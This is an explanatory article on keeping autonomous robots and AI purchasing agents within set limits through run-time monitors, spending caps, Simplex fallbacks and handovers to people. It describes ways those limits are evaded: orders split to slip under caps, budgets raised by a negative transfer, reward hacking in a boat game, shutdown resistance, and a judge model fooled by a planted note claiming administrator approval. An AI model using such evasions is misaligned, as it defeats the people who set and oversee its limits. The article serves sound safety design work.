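# Keeping AI systems that reason for themselves within set limits, and stopping them or handing over to a user when they exceed them

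## What does it mean to keep an AI system within operating limits?

An AI system's operating limits are the conditions under which it may work, the actions it may take, the resources it may use and the purposes it may serve. People set these limits before the system goes into use. They can restrict, for example, where the system operates, how fast it moves or how much money it spends. Engineers have long set such limits on machines. A lift, for instance, has a switch that cuts the motor if the car travels too far up the shaft. Setting limits is harder when a machine works out its own course of action, because its designers do not know beforehand what it will do.

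Two simple, invented examples show most of the difficulty of keeping an AI system within limits. The first is a delivery robot that carries parcels between a warehouse and the loading bays of a fenced yard, and must not leave the yard. The second is a software agent, which is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. A small firm has told this agent to keep the office stocked with supplies and given it money to buy them.

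### Automated and autonomous systems

A cheaper yard vehicle might follow a painted line and stop when something touches its bumper. A cheaper purchasing program might order twenty boxes of paper whenever the stock falls below ten. Both are automated, a word the Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Department of Defense, used for systems under prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. It called a system autonomous only if it can "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals. The delivery robot fits that definition because it receives an order such as "take this to bay six" and plans its own way round the lorries. The purchasing agent does too, because it decides which shops to compare, what to buy and when.

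*Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) still starts from this definition ten years later. The definition describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to someone or something that may then act "within specific boundaries". On this view, setting limits is part of delegating a decision and does not reduce autonomy.

At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab used a different definition, in which an autonomous system is simply a highly automated one. His early example was the unmanned balloons, loaded with explosives, that Austria sent against Venice in 1849. But the balloons made no choices, and their makers knew that all they could do was drift and explode. The Board's distinction is more useful for thinking about limits, even though real products fall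 at many points between its two extremes.

The number of possible inputs matters most for checking. The line-following vehicle has two sensors, each either on or off, so only four situations can arise. An engineer can list all four, decide the right response to each and confirm that the vehicle gives it. If the vehicle had even a crude camera, with 100 by 100 pixels that are each black or white, it could receive 2^10,000 different pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, but even the meaningful ones are too many to list.

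The Defense Science Board accepted that checking the response to every possible input "will exceed the capability of conventional testing". It recommended estimating how often the system does what it should by running thousands of simulated cases, then testing the real system on the extreme cases to see whether it behaves as simulated. If the robot completes 1,000 simulated trips without leaving the yard, the usual statistical bound gives 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Even if the simulated trips resemble the real ones, a robot that makes 200 trips a day could still get out roughly every second day.

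The purchasing agent is harder still to check. Its inputs include whatever shops put on their web pages, and its output is a chain of steps rather than a single response. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, point out that nobody programs the steps such agents take towards a goal, and that the agents are non-deterministic, so the same instruction can lead to different steps on different days. Some systems also keep learning in use. The tests they passed at the start then become out of date, as the Defense Science Board warned, because the systems' behaviour comes to depend on what they have encountered and in what order.

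### Internal reasoning

Internal reasoning means the steps a system takes to get from its inputs to a decision, whether or not anyone can read them. The term does not imply that the system is conscious. In the line-following vehicle, the steps are a few lines of code that one programmer wrote and another can read.

In most current AI systems, the decision rule comes from training rather than from a programmer. The core of such a system is a neural network, a large set of numbers that together turn an input into an output. People write a training program and choose how to score the outputs. The program then adjusts the numbers a little at a time, over many examples or trial runs, until the outputs score well. An engineer who opened up a delivery robot's network would find no line reading "slow down near people", even if the robot does slow down near people. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial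 Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program whose developers supplied only the rules of the board game Go. It arrived at new strategies and became stronger than any human player.

That freedom is much of the appeal, but it also means that good behaviour in tests can mislead. According to the Defense Science Board, a machine may reach a decision in a strikingly different way from a person. If the robot slowed down in every test because the people in the yard wore high-visibility jackets, it could hit a visitor in a grey coat.

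A language model may write text on the way to an answer. This text, called its chain of thought, may or may not reflect what drives its decision. For example, the purchasing agent might write that it chose a certain toner because the four-pack was cheaper per page. That may be the real reason. But the toner's place at the top of the search results may have mattered more, and the agent may have mentioned price only because people often do when they buy toner.

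### Four jobs

Any scheme for keeping such a system within its limits must define the limits, detect when the system is about to exceed them or already has, intervene, and leave the system in a safe state or under a person's control.

The robot's limits might be to stay inside the fence, move at less than 2 metres per second, and operate only in daylight with no ice on the ground. Makers of automated vehicles call such a list the operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions (roads, weather, speed and so on) for which they designed the vehicle. The purchasing agent's limits might be $200 per order, three approved suppliers, delivery to the office address and nothing for personal use. Most of these limits are easy to state exactly, but "nothing for personal use" is not. How to write limits for a system that reaches its own conclusions is a separate problem.

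A run-time monitor usually detects when a system is exceeding its limits. It is a separate component that checks the system while it works and can block, replace or halt its actions. The robot's monitor could be a small computer that holds a map of the fence and receives the robot's position and speed, but no information about parcels or lorries. It has to act before the robot reaches the fence, because the robot can't stop instantly. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, it needs 3 metres.

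A monitor also depends on accurate information. The Defense Science Board wanted systems to detect when they were working outside their design assumptions. Its examples included ordinary sensing, such as finding ice on a wing, and subtler cases, such as recognizing a faked GPS signal. A faked signal could lead a monitor to place the robot in the middle of the yard while it was rolling out of the gate.

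When the monitor raises an alarm, something has to act on it. In the robot, this could be a fallback controller, a simple, well-tested controller that takes over from the main system. Here it only needs to brake in a straight line. A software agent can be stopped at its execution boundary, the point where its decision becomes an action in the world. For the purchasing agent, that point is the payment request. Before then, it can fill and empty shopping baskets without spending anything. If it tries to buy $640 worth of toner, a check at the boundary compares the total with the $200 limit and blocks the order. But if it places four orders of $160 instead, each one passes, and a monitor that checks each order separately won't detect a problem.

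The intervention may come from a person, either before or after the system starts to act. The National Academy of Engineering volume describes two arrangements for unmanned aircraft. Under "management by consent", the system makes a decision and waits for the operator's approval. Under "management by exemption", it starts to act on its decision, and the operator can override it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the company's workplace agents work by consent by default. A person must approve actions that write to a connected app, unless whoever sets up the agent configures it differently.

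An automatic stop halts a system without waiting for a person to decide. In bills and press reports, "kill switch" often means a way to rapidly shut down a powerful AI model or a whole service. All of these mechanisms depend on the system not interfering. Shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents or delays a system's own shutdown, and a machine that can make its own plans could in principle make one that has this effect.

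The last job is to leave the system in a safe state, which means that it does no further harm once stopped. A car parked off the road is in a safe state. The delivery robot is in a safe state when it is at its dock with the motor off, but probably not when it has stopped in the path of a reversing lorry. For the purchasing agent, a safe state might mean that no order is half complete and the agent can no longer access the payment account.

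The alternative is a takeover, in which control passes from the system to a person. A takeover request is the system's signal that a person must take control within a given time. On the industry's scale for automated driving, which Chesterman sets out, a person in a level three car may look away from the road but must respond to a request to intervene, while a level four car can bring itself to a stop if nobody responds. Software agents also use takeovers. OpenAI explains in its help pages that when a task needs a login, ChatGPT agent pauses and prompts the user to take control of its browser.

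Detecting a problem does little good if the system then fails to stop or hand over to a user. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. By Chesterman's account, the car's software determined only 1.3 seconds before the impact, or about 23 metres away at 40 miles per hour, that it needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour and was relying on a safety driver to step in, but the system had no means of alerting her. The police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television show.

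### Agents on general sale

For a long time these questions mainly concerned people who built vehicles, weapons and industrial machines. Chatbots hardly raised them, because a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on what it has written. Staufer, Feng and colleagues observe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that agents can do harm directly, and consumers can now buy access to them. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

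According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each Dot also has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent, another of its products, to avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." Dots invite requests almost as vague. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot spots a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

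That last condition is an execution boundary, and OpenAI has built a firmer one for payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check on every purchase. So far it is available only to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This is management by consent, and the user would catch the four small toner orders if they remembered the previous three when approving the fourth.

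Outsiders can't easily tell how well other agents do the four jobs. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, which covers 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, found that those working in a browser gave users little chance to step in partway through a task. Developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of agent behaviour for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. The survey relied on public information, so some developers may have run tests without publishing the results. It is also a year old and may be out of date, since most of the products it lists had appeared or gained major new features within the previous two years.

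The current checks may not be permanent either. Steele (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI wants the agents to eventually have more control over what they buy.

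## Can limits be written down for a system that reaches its own conclusions?

Most limits fall somewhere between "no faster than 2 metres per second", which a simple circuit can check, and "only for personal use", where two careful people can disagree about whether a purchase complied.

### Speeds, payments, injuries and purposes

Physical limits are the easiest to state. Checking "inside the fence" or "below 2 metres per second" means comparing a measurement with a number, so a wrong result usually comes from a wrong measurement.

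Limits on actions and resources cover which tools a system may use and how much money or time it may spend. Checking them often requires a record of past actions as well as the current one, because whether a payment breaks a daily cap depends on the day's earlier payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A daily cap on its transfers to any one recipient can be checked exactly with a running total for each recipient and a clock that the assistant can't alter.

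Defining an action can be harder than counting how often it happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if the person writing it has found them all. For the purchasing agent, "buy" has to cover renewing a subscription, accepting a quote by email and letting a free trial turn into a paid plan.

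An outcome such as "nobody gets hurt" is easy to understand and usually easy to judge afterwards. But a monitor has to act beforehand, so it would need to predict what the robot, the lorries and the people in the yard will do next. Designers often set a physical limit instead, such as a top speed, and hope that it will secure the outcome. A robot that stays below 2 metres per second can still roll over someone's foot, and it will be needlessly slow in an empty yard. Some outcomes can be limited precisely. *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics* (Xu and Borson, 2018) gives the example of a discharge limit of 4.75 parts per million. Injuries are harder to limit because nobody can measure one until it has happened.

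Limits that depend on purpose are even harder to write down. Two orders for the same £60 coffee machine, from the same shop to the same address, can produce identical payment requests even if one machine is for the office kitchen and the other is for an employee to take home. Ray's assistant has a milder version of this problem, a ban on emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list exactly, but only a fallible judge, such as another model, can decide whether a paragraph contains personal information. "Stay within the task" is harder to check, because the task itself may be as vague as "keep the office stocked".

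Checking a speed therefore takes a reading, a spending cap a history, an injury a forecast and a purpose an interpretation.

### How an operational design domain is written

Makers of automated vehicles have gone furthest in writing exact lists of limits. To write an operational design domain, engineers usually set conditions for the road and its surroundings, the weather and light, and the other traffic. The vehicle or its operator must be able to check each condition, such as motorways with a central barrier, speeds up to 60 miles per hour, or streets within a certain map. "No heavy rain" has to become a rate in millimetres per hour, or a level of visibility that the car's sensors can estimate.

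Engineers also have to decide how to treat conditions that nobody listed. If they list only what is permitted, everything else is outside the domain, and the car may not drive past a harmless street market. If they list what is excluded instead, the car will drive in any condition they forgot to include. Conditions are easy to miss because they combine. Ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, and a car that copes with low sun and with wet roads may not cope with low sun on a wet road.

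A car can also leave its operational design domain (ODD) without doing anything wrong, for example when fog closes in. A proposed change to UN guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*) therefore replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions".

Even this kind of list depends on a broader phrase. A text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, describes an automated driving system as one that can manage all driving situations "reasonably expected" within its domain. Someone still has to decide which situations those are, and whether they include, for example, sheep on a motorway.

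Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had planned for dark traffic lights, but not for so many going dark at once. Its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, sometimes after requesting confirmation. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut. But the confirmation requests piled up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

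In the other case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles with the same fault. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. That limit is easier to check than "don't drive into deep water", but it also rules out some roads that turn out to be dry. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

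### A £500 limit on office supplies

Suppose a British firm gives its purchasing agent a single instruction, to buy routine supplies under £500. The office needs £1,470 worth of paper and toner for a mailing. The agent places three orders of £490, and each one passes, as the four small toner orders did. The agent need not intend to cheat. If it has to obtain the supplies and one large order fails, it may try smaller ones.

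Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the same pattern with three $90 purchases, a $100 limit on each and a $250 limit per day. Making the check on each purchase more accurate wouldn't help, because each is within its limit and only the $270 total is too high. They compare the pattern with structuring, which means breaking up a bank transaction to stay below a reporting threshold. US lawmakers closed this gap in the numerical limit by making it an offence to break up a transaction for the purpose of evading the report.

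The firm could try a monthly cap first. It normally spends about £900 a month, so it sets the cap at £1,000. The agent's first two orders come to £980, and the cap blocks the third. Splitting the mailing into three orders no longer gets around the limit, but the firm is left with only two thirds of the mailing, and for the rest of the month the cap will also block a £30 box of pens. If the cap resets on the first of each month, the agent can still place two orders on 31 March and the third on 1 April.

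A rolling total over the previous 30 days closes that gap. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include money reserved for orders that haven't yet gone through. Without the reservations, an agent could submit all three orders at once, and each would be checked against a total that didn't include the other two.

The total can also change after the check. If the agent approves an order at £490 and the shop then adds £25 for delivery, the firm pays £515. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering. In their insurance example, an account with $210,000 of past losses falls below the $250,000 threshold for referral, but a later document adds another $75,000. The remedy is to check the final figure again just before payment.

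A spending limit can also fail when the purchasing agent passes part of the job to a second agent and both spend from the same budget. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for running such agents, reduces the first agent's budget by whatever amount the second receives. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets. It also notes that software that pauses an agent at a spending threshold does so only after the agent has spent the money.

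Next the firm adds a list of three approved stationers. This stops payments to unknown shops, including fake ones set up to attract agents, but it also blocks the only shop that has the right toner in stock. The agent can still buy anything the approved stationers sell, which may include gift cards. A £400 gift card gets round the supplier list because someone can spend it on other things later. A list of permitted products would exclude gift cards, but it would also exclude bin bags if nobody thought to list them, and it would allow a £480 fountain pen if pens were on the list.

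The firm still has to define "routine", perhaps as anything bought at least three times in the past year. The agent then couldn't buy the first cartridge for a new printer, but it could buy thirty boxes of paper for an office that uses two. The owner would spot both mistakes immediately, but probably couldn't list every such mistake in advance.

The effect of a limit also depends on how it combines with others. In *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so adding a strict policy beside a loose one changes nothing unless the firm also removes the loose one.

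### What a monitor can enforce

Some limits can be stated exactly, but a monitor can't enforce them. Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and can do nothing but halt it before a forbidden step. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

Technically, a rule is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a point of no return, meaning a number i such that every run with the same first i steps as σ also breaks the rule. A monitor that detects when a run is approaching that point can halt the program just before it.

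"Never spend more than £1,000 in 30 days" fits the definition, because one particular payment takes the total past the cap. "Everything the firm pays for eventually arrives" doesn't, because a missing parcel might still arrive later. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it should act, and halting the agent wouldn't bring the parcel. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except serving that customer, but it can't make the seller act.

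Adding a deadline sometimes helps. A monitor can enforce "file the receipt within five actions of paying" by halting an agent that is about to use its fifth action on something else. It can't enforce "file the receipt within ten minutes", even though that rule is also a safety property, because time keeps passing after the agent is halted.

A monitor can't enforce some other limits because they depend on what might have happened as well as what did. Suppose the firm doesn't want its suppliers to learn its budget. Whether a series of orders reveals the budget depends on what the agent would have ordered with a different budget, but the monitor can check only the actual orders. The firm can instead use a stricter rule, such as forbidding messages to suppliers once the agent has opened the budget file. A monitor can enforce that, but it will also block harmless messages. Schneider pointed out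 that, at the extreme, a rule that forbids everything is always strict enough.

A monitor that can change a program's actions has more options than one that can only halt it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares what such monitors can do, using abstract machines called automata. A truncation automaton stops the program at the first forbidden action. A suppression automaton can also drop a forbidden action and let the program continue, as a lift ignores the button for a locked floor. An insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can both add and drop actions.

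Suppose a system requires an authenticated login, and a program starts with an unauthenticated one. If a truncation automaton lets that login through, the authenticated one may never follow. If it halts the program, it may cut off a run that was about to become acceptable. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login and waits for an authenticated one. The example for insertion is a San Francisco cable car, where passengers may show their tickets before or after they board. A monitor can't tell whether a boarding passenger will show her ticket later, so it inserts a ticket check immediately. If she shows the ticket again, no harm is done.

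In both examples the altered run counts as equivalent to the original. Often an altered run doesn't, for instance when the agent needs a shop's reply before it can choose its next step. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if the monitor must let acceptable actions through at once and unchanged, and the program may do anything in any order, then the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can drop and insert actions.

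Ray applies this to payments with the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold a payment back until the confirmation comes and then release both. A gate that must allow or refuse each payment immediately can't recall a payment it has allowed, and if it refuses one, it may block a transaction that would have been confirmed.

A gate can therefore stop an agent from buying the wrong things, but it can't make the agent buy the right ones. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a gate that refused forbidden steps in simulated office projects. Some errors could still get past it, including the agent's failure to take steps it should have taken. If the firm wants the office to stay stocked, a person or some other system has to detect when supplies run out.

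People who write a long set of rules may not be able to tell whether it ever blocks anything. Ray proved that no program can determine this for every rule set once the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they have reached zero. A program can determine it for ordinary caps, where the totals only rise.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers, who have argued about exact and broad limits for much longer than computer scientists, call an exact limit a rule and a broad one a standard. "No faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained that lawmakers work out the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court works out much of the content of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply. On this view, a rule is worth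 the effort when the same situation comes up often, and a standard suits situations that are rare or varied.

Rules also let people find out in advance what they may do, two officials applying a rule will usually reach the same answer, and an official has less room for favouritism. But almost any numerical limit forbids some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct, and people who want to get round it know exactly where the line is. A court applying a standard could treat three £490 orders as one order of £1,470, even if nobody had written a rule about splitting orders. Under a standard, though, nobody can be certain of the answer beforehand, and a poor judge will give poor answers.

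Xu and Borson describe a related choice in regulation between technology-based requirements, which prescribe a part such as a catalytic converter, and performance-based requirements, which prescribe a result such as miles per gallon and leave the method to the designer. Prescribed parts are easier to check but can hold back better designs, while results can be hard to define and test. Aviation regulators use both. Whether a requirement prescribes a part or a result is separate from how exact it is, though the two are easy to confuse. A miles-per-gallon figure, for example, prescribes a result and is also an exact rule.

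The new UN regulation on automated driving defines the required result much more broadly. According to UN News (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Anyone testing a car against the regulation will have to define "competent" in numbers. The regulation was still a draft at the end of July, and according to the United Nations (2026) notice, it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months.

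A company can write a rule once and apply it to millions of copies of a software agent, so Kaplow's argument would seem to favour rules for agents. But people give agents very different tasks, and rules written for people also depend on most people not searching for every gap.

### Reward hacking

Training a neural network is a search that keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not it brings the system closer to what its designers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what its designers intended.

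*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a system the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points to measure success. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

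The designers could have deducted points for fires and collisions, but that would have had the same problem as the supplier list, because each patch would close one gap and leave others for the search to find. A purchasing agent can go wrong in the same way. If its training rewards full cupboards and penalizes orders over £500, it can earn the full reward and avoid the penalty by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

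### Letting the system apply the standard

Unlike the boat-racing system, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. A good one can usually explain why the three £490 orders defeat the point of a £500 limit. It could also reject the gift card and accept the new printer's first cartridge without a list that mentions either. And since it can consider each purchase cheaply, it removes much of the cost that Kaplow associated with standards. So perhaps the firm should give the agent the standard to interpret.

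Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this for some tasks. They kept the task and the model the same and varied how strongly a record of the task's progress controlled what the model did. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the right action depends on recognizing a cue in ordinary text, showing the model the record worked at least as well as using a gate. A 35-billion-parameter model did worse with a gate that enforced its own reading of the text than with the conversation alone.

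The results were the opposite where the limits were definite. In simulated procurement projects, the model had to carry out each step once, in the right order, and repeat a step only when told to. With only the conversation to work from, a 235-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first completed 38 per cent of the projects without error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55 per cent, and a gate that refused forbidden steps raised it to 98 per cent. In one case the model wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, and then booked it again. The gap narrowed when the model reasoned before each reply.

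The main objection to relying on the agent's interpretation is that the agent then judges its own limits. A driver decides what speed is reasonable, but a court with no stake in the answer can overrule her. When an agent decides what counts as routine, it is also deciding whether its own purchase may go ahead.

This can go wrong without any deception. Kurady and colleagues imagine an insurer that requires senior review of any application with three or more significant problems. The automated steps find four. One later step attributes a problem to an address error, another removes a duplicate, and a third dismisses a discrepancy as too small to matter. The final check receives a count of one and doesn't send the application for review. Each decision is defensible, but together they settle a question the insurer had reserved for a person.

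The firm could ask a separate model to judge, but Ray's tests suggest that a judge strict enough to catch most violations might also block many harmless requests. Ray gave 23 models 132 short requests, 35 of them malicious. When Ray set the threshold to keep missed violations below 10 per cent, Google's Gemma-2-9B, which no other model clearly beat, blocked 78 per cent of the harmless requests. The test probably makes such judges look worse than they are, because the small sample forces a cautious threshold and the requests came without context. In another test, Ray paired identical actions, one instructed by the user and the other by untrusted text. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized one as riskier about 97 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for a model with 3 billion. Both are small by the standards of 2026, so larger models may well do better.

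Judges can also be manipulated. When Ray added a short note to the requests claiming that an administrator had already approved them, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. A judge may also make the same mistake as the agent. Kurady and colleagues warn that two language models with similar assumptions may agree on a misreading, in which case the error goes undetected.

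These problems are a reason to restrict what the agent's judgement can change. The firm can keep the £500 limit, the rolling £1,000 cap and the supplier list outside the agent's control, and let the agent use its reading of "routine" only to refuse a purchase or ask about it. If the agent misreads the word, the result is a late delivery, an unnecessary question or, at worst, £1,000 of unwanted stationery in any 30 days. If the agent could also raise the cap whenever it judged a purchase to be routine, the same mistake could cost the firm much more.

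## Can limits be enforced without understanding the system's reasoning?

Limits on machines that move can often be enforced without understanding the system's reasoning. Engineers regularly use controllers that are too complicated to check, and one well-tried solution is to let such a controller run the machine while a simpler device stands by to take over. The simpler device needs information about where the machine is, how fast it is going and how quickly it can stop, but not about why the controller chose a particular action.

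### The Simplex architecture

Many designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on equipment whose failure would be dangerous, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). It has three parts. A high-performance controller does the work. In the delivery robot this would be the neural network that plans a way round the lorries, and nobody has to prove it safe. The fallback controller, which in the robot only brakes, is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct. The run-time monitor sits between both controllers and the motors. Many times a second, it reads the robot's position and speed and applies a switching rule. While the rule allows, the monitor passes the network's commands through unchanged. Otherwise it disconnects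 the network and hands control to the fallback controller.

The network's internal reasoning plays no part in this. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that checking the monitor and the fallback gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check whenever they change the main controller. A company that retrains its robots' network every month could keep the same monitor for years. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in the whole system, but that designers still need some confidence in the main controller. If the network kept driving a robot at the fence, the monitor would keep the robot in the yard, but the robot would deliver very few parcels.

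Researchers have also tried to prove neural networks safe by analysing the networks themselves. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), a group of 14 specialists, judge in their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that this scales badly to the large models now going into vehicles and robots. They would rather prove properties of smaller, well-defined parts of the machine and put a Simplex layer underneath the whole system.

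### Braking before the fence

The switching rule depends on the difference between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it satisfies every limit at that moment, so the robot is in an admissible state anywhere inside the fence. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the robot in admissible states from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can no longer avoid the wall.

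*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a monitor checking only whether the robot's next position was inside the fence would act too late, because a moving machine has inertia. The monitor should let a command through only if it leads to a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can still stop the robot in time. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the yard.

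For the yard robot, recoverable means able to stop before the fence. If the robot is moving towards the fence at speed v, its brakes take effect after a delay t, and they then slow it at a rate a, it travels

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. The first term is the distance it covers before the brakes take effect, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Suppose the robot now has better brakes and electronics than before, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second every second. At 2 metres per second it needs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres. At 4 metres per second it needs 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 metres, because doubling the speed doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

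These figures assume perfect sensors and a dry yard. Each row in the table below adds another source of error to the row above it.

| Conditions | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Distance needed at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, dry ground | 1.4 m | 4.8 m |
| True speed up to 10 per cent above the reading | 1.7 m | 5.7 m |
| Position wrong by up to 0.5 m | 2.2 m | 6.2 m |
| Wet ground that halves the braking | 3.4 m | 11.1 m |

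If the monitor always used the largest figure, the robot would have to stay 11 metres from the fence even on a dry day at walking pace. A better monitor recalculates the distance from the current speed. With perfect sensors on dry ground, the robot could then move at about 1 metre per second half a metre from the fence, so it could creep up to a loading bay. But slowing down doesn't help with the position error. If the robot may be half a metre closer to the fence than its sensors indicate, the monitor can never let it go within half a metre of the fence. If a bay is closer than that, the firm will have to buy a better positioning system or move the bay.

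Nesti and colleagues tested a small wheeled rover in the corridors of their laboratory. A neural network steered it, while a monitor measured distances ten times a second with LiDAR, a laser scanner. Both ran on the same chip, but the network was in an isolated compartment with no direct connection to the motors. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. Because the wheels slipped, the team set the distances for these steps by experiment rather than relying on a formula, and checked them by driving the rover at a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second.

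When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one sensor cycle, or a tenth of a second. The team also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. Protection was weaker at the sides because larger side zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. The team accepted smaller zones partly because the network normally couldn't command more than 1 metre per second, so the monitor's protection depended slightly on the controller it was meant to guard against.

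A monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the network. If it switches back as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and make the machine unstable. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues balanced a pole on a rotating arm. Their monitor calculated a number that was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which they estimated that the fallback controller could recover. The fallback took over at 1, and the network resumed only when the number fell below 0.1. The monitor should strictly have predicted the next state, since one bad command could carry the pole past the edge between two checks. The team left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their tests.

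### Aircraft and simulated cars

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit gave warnings, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on these jets for less than two years, took over. It rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

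In this case the high-performance controller was a person. Auto GCAS had to establish only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not whether the pilot was unconscious, distracted or confused. The warnings had no effect because they relied on the pilot to act. One rescue doesn't show how often false alarms occur, and this matters to fighter pilots, who sometimes fly low on purpose. One of the design goals Hobbs and colleagues recommend is avoiding nuisance interventions.

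A classic Simplex design needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe. Proving this is easy for a robot that only has to brake, but very hard for 15 aircraft converging in the same airspace. Mehmood and colleagues found that the fallback doesn't have to be trustworthy either, provided the monitor checks each fallback plan before relying on it. They call this design Black-Box Simplex.

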